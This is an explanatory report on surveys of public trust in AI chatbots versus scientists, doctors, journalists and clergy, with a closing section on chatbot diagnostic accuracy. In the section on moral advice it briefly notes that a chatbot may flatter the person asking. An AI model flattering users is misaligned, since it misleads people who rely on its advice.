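AP-NORC asked people how likely they would be to consider information factual if various parties had verified it. For an AI bot or agent, 9% said extremely or very likely, compared with 49% for scientists and 39% for an academic institution. Two-thirds said they would be "not too" or "not at all" likely to consider information factual if AI had verified it, compared with 16% for scientists. For information that "most people think" is true, 11% said extremely or very likely, which is within the margin of error of the AI figure.

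The share of people who would be extremely or very likely to accept something that scientists had verified fell from 63% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, but that is still more than five times the share for AI.

The question treats AI and scientists as alternatives, although scientists use AI in their own work. It also doesn't specify what the AI was checking. People might accept an AI's check of a long calculation but reject its verdict on a vaccine. Still, the result shows that Americans give very little weight to "an AI checked this" on its own, so a company or agency that advertises AI fact-checking probably won't win over doubters that way.

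### News from journalists and from chatbots

The best international evidence on trust in news is the *Digital News Report*, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers 97,520 people in 48 markets, mostly countries. On average, 37% said they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest figure since the series began in 2015. Only 20% trusted chatbots' answers about news, close to the 22% who trusted news on social media. The United Kingdom had both the lowest trust in chatbots, at 6%, and the lowest weekly use of them for news, at 4%.

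A chatbot and a doctor are independent sources, but a chatbot has no reporters, so its account of yesterday's election depends on what journalists have published. People who distrust the press have little reason to trust a chatbot's summary of it, and even those who trust the press may worry that the chatbot got the story wrong. It would therefore be surprising if chatbots scored higher on trust than news in general.

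According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Although only 37% of the public trust news, this doesn't show that users trust chatbots more than journalists, because people who use chatbots for news follow the news unusually closely, and such people also tend to trust it more. A fair comparison would use the same users' trust in news, which neither chapter gives.

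About a third of people who get news from chatbots have asked one to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People who suspect that owners or politicians control the newspapers may see a foreign chatbot as more neutral.

In the United States, the size of journalists' lead over chatbots depends on the question. In AP-NORC's ranking of sources of information on government, 27% of respondents had high trust in public broadcasters and 20% in national newspapers, while chatbots came last with 7%. The lead narrowed to two points when the question was how often each is "based on factual information", with 18% answering "always" or "often" for media reporting and 16% for AI chat programs. But more people answered "rarely" or "never" for AI chat programs (41%) than for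 the media (34%).

### Instead of experts or alongside them?

In a second poll, of 2,480 adults in May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. If these people were using the tools instead of seeing a doctor, the low accuracy ratings would not be very reassuring.

Most people who use AI for health information seem to use it in addition to doctors. In KFF's March report, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, two and a half times the share who had used AI. *Americans turning to AI to supplement healthcare visits* (HealthLeaders, 2026) summarises a West Health and Gallup study, which found that over half of recent users turned to AI because they like to do their own research before or after seeing a doctor.

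But many people don't consult a professional after asking a chatbot about their health. Of those who had used AI for physical health advice, 58% told KFF that they followed up with a doctor or other provider. Only 42% of those who used it for mental health advice followed up with a mental health professional. The people who did not follow up were about 12% of all adults for physical health and 9% for mental health. Not all of them used AI in place of a doctor, since many questions about a sore throat don't require one. The poll cannot count the more worrying cases, in which someone needed care but didn't seek it because the chatbot's answer reassured them.

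Much more alarmingly, the Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 51% of adults have used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. This is hard to believe of all American adults, because in Pew's June survey only 51% used chatbots for any purpose, and only 34% used them for health. Even allowing for other kinds of AI, nearly every chatbot user would have to have made such a decision. The figure may describe a narrower group, or respondents may have counted minor decisions as important.

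Cost and access matter most for young and low-income users. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said a major reason they used AI was that they wanted quick information or support, while 19% said they couldn't afford a provider and 18% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Cost was a major reason for 29% of users under 30 and 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30, but only 6% of those aged 50 and over.

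The evidence is mixed on whether people without health insurance are more likely to use chatbots for health information. Pasquini and colleagues found that 32% of uninsured adults and 21% of insured adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, and the difference remained after they accounted for age, income and other factors. KFF found no difference for physical health, but 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. But Kikuchi and colleagues found that upper-income adults and graduates were among the most likely to use chatbots for health. The typical user can therefore probably afford a doctor and wants a faster answer, while a smaller group has few other options and isn't really choosing the chatbot over a doctor.

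People who consult a chatbot instead of a doctor have to judge its answers themselves. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell true from false health information from AI chatbots, as were 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly. For information from a doctor, the figure for all adults was 80%. Patients can rarely check a doctor's advice, so the 80% probably reflects trust in doctors more than skill at spotting their mistakes.

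The case that people use chatbots in addition to other sources is stronger for news. Only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey called AI their main source of news. Of those who used chatbots for news, 38% were "news lovers", the institute's term for the most intensive news consumers, compared with 22% of everyone surveyed. These users consult more outlets than most people, and the chatbot is one of many sources they use.

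It is less clear how often they go on to read the journalism itself. In the 27 markets where the institute asked, 42% of chatbot news users said they always or often click through to the original source, compared with 44% for search engines and 36% for social media. Those chatbot users make up only 4% of all respondents, because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. The UK figure of 1% is also a share of all respondents, not of chatbot users.

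People who click through from a chatbot are also more likely than search or social media users to say they want to verify the story or learn about its source, though people tend to overstate such behaviour in surveys. Meanwhile, traffic from Google searches to more than 2,500 publishers' sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by the Reuters Institute. Many in the industry blame the AI summaries that Google now shows above its links. If they are right, some readers are replacing journalism with AI text without having decided to trust a chatbot.

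### The comparisons side by side

The questions differ too much for anyone to compare percentages down a column, but most rows allow a fair comparison across.

| Source | Population | Question | Chatbots or AI | Experts or journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | US adults who get health information from each source, October 2025 | Is the information extremely or very accurate? | 18% | Doctors and other providers 65%, journalists 13% |
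| Kikuchi and colleagues | US adults who use chatbots for health, June 2026 | Is the information extremely or very helpful? | 47% | Not asked |
| Sobolev and Sleboda | 10,035 US adults, 2024 | Would you trust an AI diagnosis as much as or more than a human expert's? | 15.1% | Comparison is in the question |
| KFF, March report | US adults, by use of AI for physical health | Do you trust AI a great deal or a fair amount for reliable health information? | Users 69%, non-users 18% | Not reported |
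| KFF, June report | 2,480 US adults, May 2026 | Are you confident you can tell true from false health information from this source? | 56% | Doctors and other providers 80% |
| AP-NORC | 1,036 US adults, July–August 2026 | Are you extremely or very likely to consider information factual if this party verified it? | 9% | Scientists 49%, the media 17% |
| Reuters Institute | 97,520 people in 48 markets, 2026 | Do you trust news from this source? | 20% (UK 6%) | News in general 37% |

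## Do people trust chatbots as much as clergy on moral and religious questions?

Most people probably trust chatbots less than clergy on moral and religious questions, though clergy have a weaker lead over chatbots than doctors or scientists do. In the United States, 30% of adults agree that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. In Ireland, more than twice as many people trust clergy to tell the truth as trust AI. However, participants in the Global Dialogues trusted chatbots more than faith leaders. Judging whether people are right is harder here than in medicine, because many moral and religious questions have no answer that everyone accepts.

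### Advice from AI and advice from a pastor

The 30% comes from Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026). Barna, an American company that researches faith and culture, surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later, using quotas to make each sample representative. Among practising Christians, 34% agreed that AI's spiritual advice is just as trustworthy as a pastor's, and 60% disagreed. Agreement was higher among Millennials (44%) and Generation Z (39%), so it must be well below 30% among older adults.

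Barna gives margins of error of 2.0 points for adults and 2.8 for pastors. Those look too small, since even random samples of these sizes would have margins of about 2.5 and 4.7 points. Practising Christians are only part of the adult sample, so the difference between their 34% and the 30% for all adults may be due to chance.

The wording matters more than the sampling error. People can agree that two advisers are equally trustworthy because they trust both or because they trust neither, and many Americans have limited trust in pastors. In 2022 Barna data reported by Acts Social, 23% of adults and 4% of non-Christians said pastors were "definitely" a trustworthy source of wisdom. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are shown in a survey. A question that offered "AI", "a pastor" and "both equally" as answers would have been more informative.

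Barna also asked about trust in AI's advice on particular parts of life, and about worries:

| | US adults | Practising Christians | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would completely or somewhat trust AI with growing spiritually | Not given | 48% | 12% |
| Would completely or somewhat trust AI with having a sense of meaning or purpose | Not given | 54% | 6% |
| Worry about AI misinterpreting scripture | 74% | 83% | 94% |
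| Worry about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | Not given | 72% | 63% |
| Worry about AI acting as a replacement for God | Not given | 65% | 79% |

If 34% of practising Christians rate AI's advice as highly as a pastor's and 83% worry about its reading of scripture, at least 17% must do both (34 + 83 − 100). That is at least half of those who rate the advice so highly. The two views aren't necessarily inconsistent, since these people may also worry about pastors misreading scripture, or about other people being misled.

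Pastors may have little trust in AI because they know the subject better, have something to lose, or lack practice with it. About 16% of them use AI often in their personal lives, compared with 44% of practising Christians. But pastors are less worried than their congregations about being replaced. Practising Christians rely on AI less than their stated trust suggests. About a third had asked it for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month, and such questions ranked well below everyday tasks.

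Barna produced the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches. Such a company could benefit from the findings, since Christians who are open to AI but worried about its theology are natural customers for AI tools made for churches. That is no reason to dismiss the figures, but Barna's headline about a new "spiritual authority" overstates them, because most practising Christians rejected the comparison with a pastor.

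### Clergy in other surveys

In the Global Dialogues figures published by Agnew, 56.6% of participants trusted chatbots and 44.2% trusted faith and community leaders. The question was about acting in people's best interests, not about religion, and it grouped priests and imams with community leaders such as the head of a residents' association. Some participants may also have been thinking of leaders of a faith they don't share. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chatbots' 12-point lead here is much less certain than their 30-point lead over politicians.

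By contrast, the Irish telephone survey (Ipsos B&A, 2024) found that 57% of people trusted clergy to tell the truth, down four points in a year, while 24% trusted AI. AI may have scored lower because interviewers read it out in a list of "different types of people". Trust in AI rose to 29% in 2025, but Adworld's *Influencers, Politicians and AI Rank Lowest in Ipsos B&A Trust Index* gives no clergy figure for that year. In Britain, Ipsos (2025) found that trust in clergy had dropped eight points in a year, to 55%. Even if trust in Irish clergy fell as much, it would still have been about 20 points higher than trust in AI.

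People can believe that priests tell the truth without approving of them. In a 2025 poll for the Iona Institute, a Christian advocacy group, 33% of Irish adults viewed priests and nuns positively and 33% negatively, according to the National Catholic Register's *Poll Takes Pulse of Religion, Spirituality in Ireland*.

Clergy are trusted less in the United States. Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans' Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* (2026) cites a December 2025 Gallup poll in which only 27% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of clergy as high or very high, while 48% rated them average and 18% low. The share rating them high or very high averaged 56% from 2000 to 2009. Christian Daily's *American public have less trust in church pastors* traces the start of the decline to early 2002, when reports emerged of sexual abuse by Catholic priests and its cover-up. The gap in trust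 between clergy and chatbots can therefore close even if trust in chatbots does not rise.

Internationally, trust in chatbots may already be fairly close to trust in clergy. Ipsos (2024) found that 29% of people in its global survey considered clergy trustworthy. Ipsos (2026) found that 23% of people across 31 countries considered AI chatbots trustworthy, while 40% considered them untrustworthy. The six-point difference is only a rough guide because the figures are two years apart.

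### Religious people ask chatbots more often

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, found that the more religious Americans are, the more often they ask chatbots for moral advice. Yet the Vatican has warned against putting artefacts in God's place, and an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash.

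The researchers, most of them at Boston College, surveyed 348 people in March 2025 and 347 in September, recruiting them through Prolific and balancing the samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Participants said how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from a chatbot, on scales from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The correlation between religious practice and seeking moral advice from chatbots was 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics, people who scored one point higher on religious practice scored an average of 0.30 points higher on seeking chatbot advice. By that estimate, someone who prays and attends services daily would score about 1.8 points higher than someone who never does either.

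Much of this seems to reflect a general habit of asking for advice. Zheng and colleagues also measured how often people sought moral advice from 13 other sources, none of them religious or AI. In March, each point of religious practice went with 0.256 points more of this general advice-seeking, and each point of general advice-seeking went with 0.882 points more of asking chatbots. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through the general habit:

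**0.256 × 0.882 ≈ 0.226, out of a total of 0.316**

That is just over 70%, compared with about 45% in September. A smaller part was explained by the belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on morals, but in September religious practice no longer predicted that belief after adjustment for demographics.

These calculations can't establish causes, because the researchers measured everything at one point in time. People who tend to choose high numbers on any frequency scale would also produce some of the pattern. The samples were mostly Christian or non-religious, with only four Muslims and four Jews in each sample. Still, the results fit Barna's finding that practising Christians use AI more than other Americans, and they suggest that believers use chatbots in addition to their other advisers rather than in place of them.

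### When people rate the advice itself

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people rated moral reasoning by GPT models and by humans. In one, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary Americans. The other compared advice from GPT-4o, now an old model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in *The New York Times*. Nine hundred participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

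Style may explain part of such results. In an earlier study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 US adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without being told which were which, and rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to writing style and points out that undergraduates wrote the human answers. This objection applies less to Dillion and colleagues' second comparison, since Appiah writes for a living. But his column also has to interest newspaper readers, and the raters did not have to live with the advice.

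People can also rate a text highly without wanting a machine as their adviser. Zheng and colleagues cite Yin and colleagues (2024), who found that AI responses helped people feel heard, but less so when labelled as AI. They also cite Wenger and colleagues (2026), who found that people chose to receive empathy from humans even though they rated AI's empathy higher. So the fact that people rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's is good evidence that they like the advice, but weaker evidence that they would trust a chatbot over a person they know.

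### Calibration without an agreed answer

Measuring the calibration gap (expected minus measured accuracy) requires questions with known answers, and some religious questions have them. Anyone can check which gospel describes the visit of the wise men. Anyone can also check what a tradition teaches, if the question names the tradition. Catholics baptise infants and Baptists don't, so a plain "yes" to "Should we baptise our baby?" agrees with one church and contradicts the other. On questions with checkable answers, researchers could measure the gap for both chatbots and pastors.

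There is no answer key for whether a woman should give up her job to care for her father. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* illustrates the difficulty with MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program. An ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she scored how strongly four duties applied (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just), then chose the response she thought right. The program looked for a rule that would reproduce all her choices. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it approximated the opinions of the person who trained it.

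The same problem affects any attempt to score a chatbot's moral advice. Suppose a user expects 80% of the advice to be right, and the chatbot agrees with a Catholic theologian on 60% of a set of dilemmas and with a secular philosopher on 90%. The user overtrusts the chatbot by 20 points if the theologian's answers are the standard, and undertrusts it by 10 if the philosopher's are. Better data would not settle which figure is correct.

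Contradictions do set a limit on how reliable an adviser can be, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose researchers give a chatbot each dilemma twice, changing only morally irrelevant details, and get opposite verdicts on a share d of the dilemmas. At least one verdict in each such pair must be wrong, so

**share of wrong verdicts ≥ d / 2**

If 20% of the pairs of verdicts conflict, at least 10% of the verdicts are wrong. Researchers could test pastors the same way. But the test can't show that an adviser is right, since an adviser can be consistently wrong.

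When people can't check advice, they have to judge the adviser. They may ask whether a pastor is sincere, lives by their shared faith and cares what happens to them. These questions are more about what Mayer and colleagues call integrity and benevolence than about ability. People can have good or bad grounds for these judgements too. The abuse scandals gave people good reason to trust churches less, but respondents in the Iona Institute's poll also overestimated the number of child abusers among the clergy by nearly 4 to 1.

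### Can a chatbot be a moral adviser?

One argument for taking moral advice from chatbots is that they draw on a wide range of sources. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist quoted in Falk's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, argues that a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences, whereas a language model "basically knows the Internet". A chatbot is also available at any hour, and people may tell it things they would be ashamed to tell their priest. It can set out how a Catholic, a Buddhist and a utilitarian would each approach a problem, and the quality of an argument doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine produced it.

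Critics reply that knowing what people have written about morality is different from judging well. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that the idea of an artificial moral expert assumes that moral expertise is possible, which philosophers dispute. A chatbot also usually hears only one side of a quarrel, can't visit the family, and may flatter the person asking. It doesn't share the user's faith or have to see the user again after giving advice.

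How much a user needs to trust a chatbot depends on what they do with its advice. A user who asks for the considerations on each side and then weighs them needs to trust the chatbot only to describe them fairly, which they can check against books or with other people. If they simply accept its verdict, they have to trust its judgement, and there is no agreed test for that. There is no agreed test for a pastor's judgement either, but a congregation may know how its pastor has behaved and can hold the pastor accountable for it.

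Clergy do more than give advice. In Catholic teaching, only a priest can give the absolution that a Catholic seeks in confession, so a chatbot could describe the sacrament but not perform it.

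## Why do the surveys disagree?

Surveys of trust in chatbots differ largely because they use different samples and different questions. Trust varies greatly between countries, and people who use chatbots trust them far more than people who don't. Question wording probably matters a great deal too, but its effect is harder to measure because surveys with different wording usually differ in other ways.

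The highest and lowest results come from the Global Dialogues and AP-NORC's poll, which have almost nothing in common. Two more survey reports fall between them. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped fund the study. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents surveys by the American polling company Morning Consult.

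| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project | Online volunteers in about 70 countries, 2025 | Chatbots, on acting in their best interests | 55% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Online panels in 47 countries, 2024–25 | AI systems, on willingness to trust them | 46% |
| Laughlin | US adults, May 2026 | "AI" in general | 37% |
| Reuters Institute | Online panels in 48 markets, 2026 | News from chatbots | 20% |
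| AP-NORC | Random sample of US adults, 2026 | Information about government from chatbots | 7% |

### Nigeria and Canada

Morning Consult asks people in 28 countries whether they trust ChatGPT to do the right thing. Laughlin reports net trust, the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it. In spring 2026 this was +80 in Nigeria and +73 in India, but +18 in the United States, +11 in the United Kingdom and +3 in Canada. Everyone answered the same question about the same product, so wording can't explain the 77-point gap between Nigeria and Canada. Some of the gap might exist because people in some countries give higher ratings to nearly everything.

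Gillespie and colleagues found a similar divide. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The team's summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), reports that the difference remained after the researchers took age and education into account. China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries most favourable to AI. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that AI offers people in emerging economies more relative to what they already have, but the survey did not test this explanation.

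The mix of countries may account for most of the distance between this study's 46% and the Global Dialogues' 55%. For the overall figure to be 46%, advanced economies must carry about 61% of the weight. Yet only about a seventh of the world's people live in them, and the Global Dialogues allot places to regions by population. Weighting Gillespie and colleagues' two figures by population gives

**1/7 × 39% + 6/7 × 57% ≈ 54%**

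The match is this close partly by luck, because the questions differed and the emerging economies in the study may not resemble the rest. Still, the Global Dialogues' result looks much less odd next to other worldwide surveys than next to American ones.

Some of the difference between countries may come from how people were sampled, since online panels miss people without internet access, who are more common in poorer countries.

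### Online volunteers and random samples

Opt-in samples alone do not seem to produce high trust, because other online surveys often don't find it. The Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026), for example, used an online YouGov survey, and only 6% of its British respondents trusted news from chatbots.

In the United States, online polls and random samples agree closely on how many people use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from a randomly recruited panel. In February 2026, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024. In Morning Consult's online surveys, use rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. This agreement makes it less likely that American online samples consist mainly of AI enthusiasts, though the two kinds of survey could still differ on trust.

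The Global Dialogues could still have that problem. Banks reports that about half of participants used AI daily by choice, while 24% of Americans in Pew's survey used chatbots daily. But in the same Pew survey, 51% said they interacted with AI at least once a day, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

### Users and non-users

The effect of having more users in a sample follows from simple arithmetic. If u is the share of respondents who use chatbots, then

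**overall trust = u × trust among users + (1 − u) × trust among non-users**

The Reuters Institute found that 44% of users and 17% of non-users trusted news from chatbots, but it doesn't define "users". They are almost certainly the roughly 10% of respondents who used chatbots for news each week, which means the "non-users" include many people who use chatbots for other things. With that share, overall trust would be 19.7% (0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17), which matches the reported 20%. If "users" meant everyone who uses generative AI weekly, which was 34% of people across six markets in 2025, overall trust would be about 26%.

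At these rates, trust would be 31% in a sample where half the people were users and 44% in a sample made up only of users. Having too many users in a sample can therefore raise the result a good deal, but it can't by itself explain the gap between the Reuters Institute's 20% and the Global Dialogues' 55%.

Non-users don't explain AP-NORC's low figure either. The survey found that 7% of American adults have high trust in chatbots' information about government. About half of adults use chatbots, so even if that entire 7% were users, only about 14% of users would have high trust.

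Differences in use may explain part of the gap in trust between countries. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80% of people in emerging economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. If users were 27 points more trusting than non-users, as in the Reuters Institute's data, the 22-point difference in use would account for about 6 points of the 18-point gap in trust.

Using chatbots may build trust in them, but Pew's survey offers some evidence that distrust also keeps people from using them. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% said a major reason was that they didn't trust them to give accurate information, and another 30% called it a minor reason. More cited lack of interest (60%) or privacy worries (54%) as a major reason. The Reuters Institute also found that people use chatbots more in countries where trust in them for news is higher, and that this link is stronger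 than for social media. The Institute suggests this is because people come across news on social media by accident but have to decide to ask a chatbot for it.

### "AI", ChatGPT and "your chatbot"

People may think of different things when a survey asks about "AI". When Pew asked Americans what type of AI they thought of first, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. People might therefore trust a named chatbot more than AI in general.

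Morning Consult's American results seem to confirm this. In May 2026, 63% of adults trusted AI only a little or not at all, while Google's Gemini had net trust of +23. But the answers behind these figures are surprisingly similar:

| | Trust a lot or some | Unfavourable answers | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 37% | 63% | Not offered |
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% |

Nearly the same share of people trusted each, but Gemini had higher net trust (the share who trust minus the share who distrust) because people could say they had no opinion, and almost half did. Headlines about net trust and about the share who trust can therefore give opposite impressions of much the same public.

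Gillespie and colleagues came closer to an experiment by randomly assigning each respondent to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Trust was low for all four, which suggests that replacing "AI" with "generative AI" has little effect on its own. Asking about "your chatbot" could still have a larger effect, because it makes people think of a product they chose.

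The cut-off for counting someone as trusting also matters. AP-NORC's figure for chatbots rises from 7% to 29% if it includes people with a "moderate amount" of trust. That is close to KFF's figure of a third of American adults who trust AI at least a fair amount for health information. Much of the apparent difference between government and health as topics may come from the answer scales.

The Global Dialogues' high figure is hard to explain by its asking about best interests rather than accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in all 47 countries had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, its security and its effects on people and society. If that pattern carried over to chatbots, a question about accuracy should produce more trust than one about good intentions. Perhaps people judge AI's effect on society harshly and their own chatbot's intentions kindly, but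 the difference would then come from asking about "your chatbot" instead of "AI", not from asking about honesty instead of competence.

### Compared with whom?

The choice of institutions decides whether a middling score looks good. Morning Consult asked Americans whom they trusted to use AI responsibly:

| | Net trust to use AI responsibly |
|---|---|
| Yourself | +16 |
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | −1 |
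| Your employer | −6 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| News organisations | −22 |
| The federal government | −28 |

Americans distrust AI companies but trust them more than their government, so a report could accurately state either finding alone. Similarly, respondents in the Global Dialogues trusted chatbots more than elected representatives but less than family doctors.

People asked about "politicians" may also think of the worst ones, while "my doctor" refers to someone they know and may have chosen. Comparing "your chatbot" with "politicians" would then favour the chatbot, and comparing "AI" with "my doctor" would favour the doctor. None of these surveys asked about both "doctors" and "my doctor", so we can't use them to estimate how much the wording matters.

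Differences in what the surveys compare chatbots with can't explain all of the disagreement. AP-NORC's list included the president, a politician whom many Americans dislike, and chatbots still ranked below him as a source of information about government.

### Trusting the tool but not its maker

In the Global Dialogues, 55% of participants trusted chatbots and about 34% trusted the companies that build them, so at least 21% trusted chatbots without trusting the companies. Morning Consult found a smaller gap among Americans, with net trust of +18 for ChatGPT and +9 for OpenAI, which makes it.

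Other American surveys find little confidence in the companies:

- In Pew's survey, 59% had not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and only 8% had a great deal or quite a bit.
- In Morning Consult's, 12% agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% that the companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks.
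- A poll of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, described by Wilkins (2026) in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, asked about nine technology executives. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him to act responsibly on AI, while 69% did not trust OpenAI's Sam Altman.

British opinion seems similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies.

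People can reasonably trust a product more than its maker. They test the chatbot every time they use it, but have no similar experience with the company. Questions about companies also raise issues such as jobs and personal data, which have little to do with whether a recipe or a translation is right. Trusting the chatbot more than the company is harder to defend when the question is whether the chatbot acts in its user's best interests, because the company decides how it behaves. People who trust a chatbot because they think it has no agenda may be overlooking the company's influence on it.

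### More use without more trust

In Pew's surveys, chatbot use has grown while attitudes toward AI have stayed negative. Although 49% of Americans now use chatbots, 40% expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years and only 16% expect it to do good. Confidence in AI companies was no higher than in 2024, when far fewer people used chatbots. Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one, but this probably didn't create the increase, because the older wording also counted people who had tried one and given up.

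The contrast is sharpest between age groups. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society, compared with 23% and 35% of those 65 and over. The age group that uses chatbots most is also the most pessimistic, though people can worry about AI's effect on society and still trust its answers. Of all chatbot users, 58% said chatbots make them better informed, and 10% said less informed.

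People may also use a tool they don't trust because it saves time or their job seems to require it. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% were regular users who weren't willing to trust it. Half of employees felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI.

New users can lower the share of users who trust chatbots without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 33 people in 100 use chatbots, and that 69% of users and 18% of non-users trust them, the rates KFF found for health. About 35 of the 100 then trust chatbots. If 16 typical non-users start using chatbots and keep their old opinions, use rises to 49% and trust among users falls to about 52%, but about 35 people still trust chatbots.

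Whether trust in AI appears to be rising depends partly on the starting date. In Morning Consult's polling, trust rose with use at first but later stopped following it. Americans' average net trust in ten AI brands rose from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The share of adults who don't trust AI at all grew from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. AP-NORC, by contrast, found that fewer Americans lacked confidence in AI's information in 2026 than in 2024. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since Morning Consult's brand scores were also higher in April 2026 than at the start of 2025.

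Elsewhere, use and trust have often risen together. Net trust in ChatGPT rose over the year in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives the change, and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. In Japan, ChatGPT and Gemini each increased their share of users by 15.5 points, and trust in both grew.

### Varying one thing at a time

The differences in trust between countries and between users and non-users are well established, because people in each group have answered the same survey question. We don't yet know what causes those differences. Opt-in samples, the wording "your chatbot" and the institutions chosen for comparison are plausible reasons why surveys disagree, but their separate effects are unclear because the surveys compared here changed several of these features at once.

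A pollster could separate some of these causes by surveying a random sample of 4,000 adults in one country. Each person would first rate either politicians or their own doctor, then rate either "AI" or "the chatbot you use most" on either accuracy or good intentions. Randomly assigning these three choices would create eight groups of 500. Half the sample would get each option, so for each choice the pollster could compare two groups of 2,000, with a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference. People who don't use chatbots would need a version about "a chatbot such as ChatGPT". The pollster could also ask an opt-in panel the same questions to see how much the type of sample affects the answers.

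## How accurate are chatbots next to the people and institutions they are compared with?

The clearest comparison comes from medicine, where an AI system built by Microsoft correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, while physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. For news and elections, researchers have published many error rates for chatbots but hardly any for the journalists and officials people might ask instead. These studies can show that chatbots make many mistakes, but not whether they make more than journalists or officials would.

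### Diagnosing simulated patients

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, has a single language model play a panel of five doctors, who rank the likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to needless expense and check the panel's work. Microsoft published its results in *Science* in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system got 83% of the very hard cases right, while physicians got 22% without textbooks or online references and 36% with them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

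*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The very hard cases are 304 diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The physician or AI reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. Another language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help. A further model grades the diagnosis, counting it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

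AI models both ran the exam and marked it, but there was little sign that the marking favoured AI. When Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from humans, they disagreed with the automatic grader on only five. In four of those, they thought it had marked a correct diagnosis as wrong.

The public can't use MAI-DxO, but its accuracy comes mainly from the underlying model rather than the panel of imaginary doctors. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3, then a leading public model, scored 78.6% with little more than an instruction to ask questions and order tests. MAI-DxO running on o3 scored 79.9%, or 85.5% when Microsoft set it up for maximum accuracy. The panel mainly saved money, cutting the estimated cost per case from $7,850 to $2,397 at about the same accuracy. An ordinary model would probably beat these physicians too if it could order the same tests. But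 a patient at home can't order a biopsy and may not mention the symptom that matters, so the score doesn't measure how well lay people do with a chatbot.

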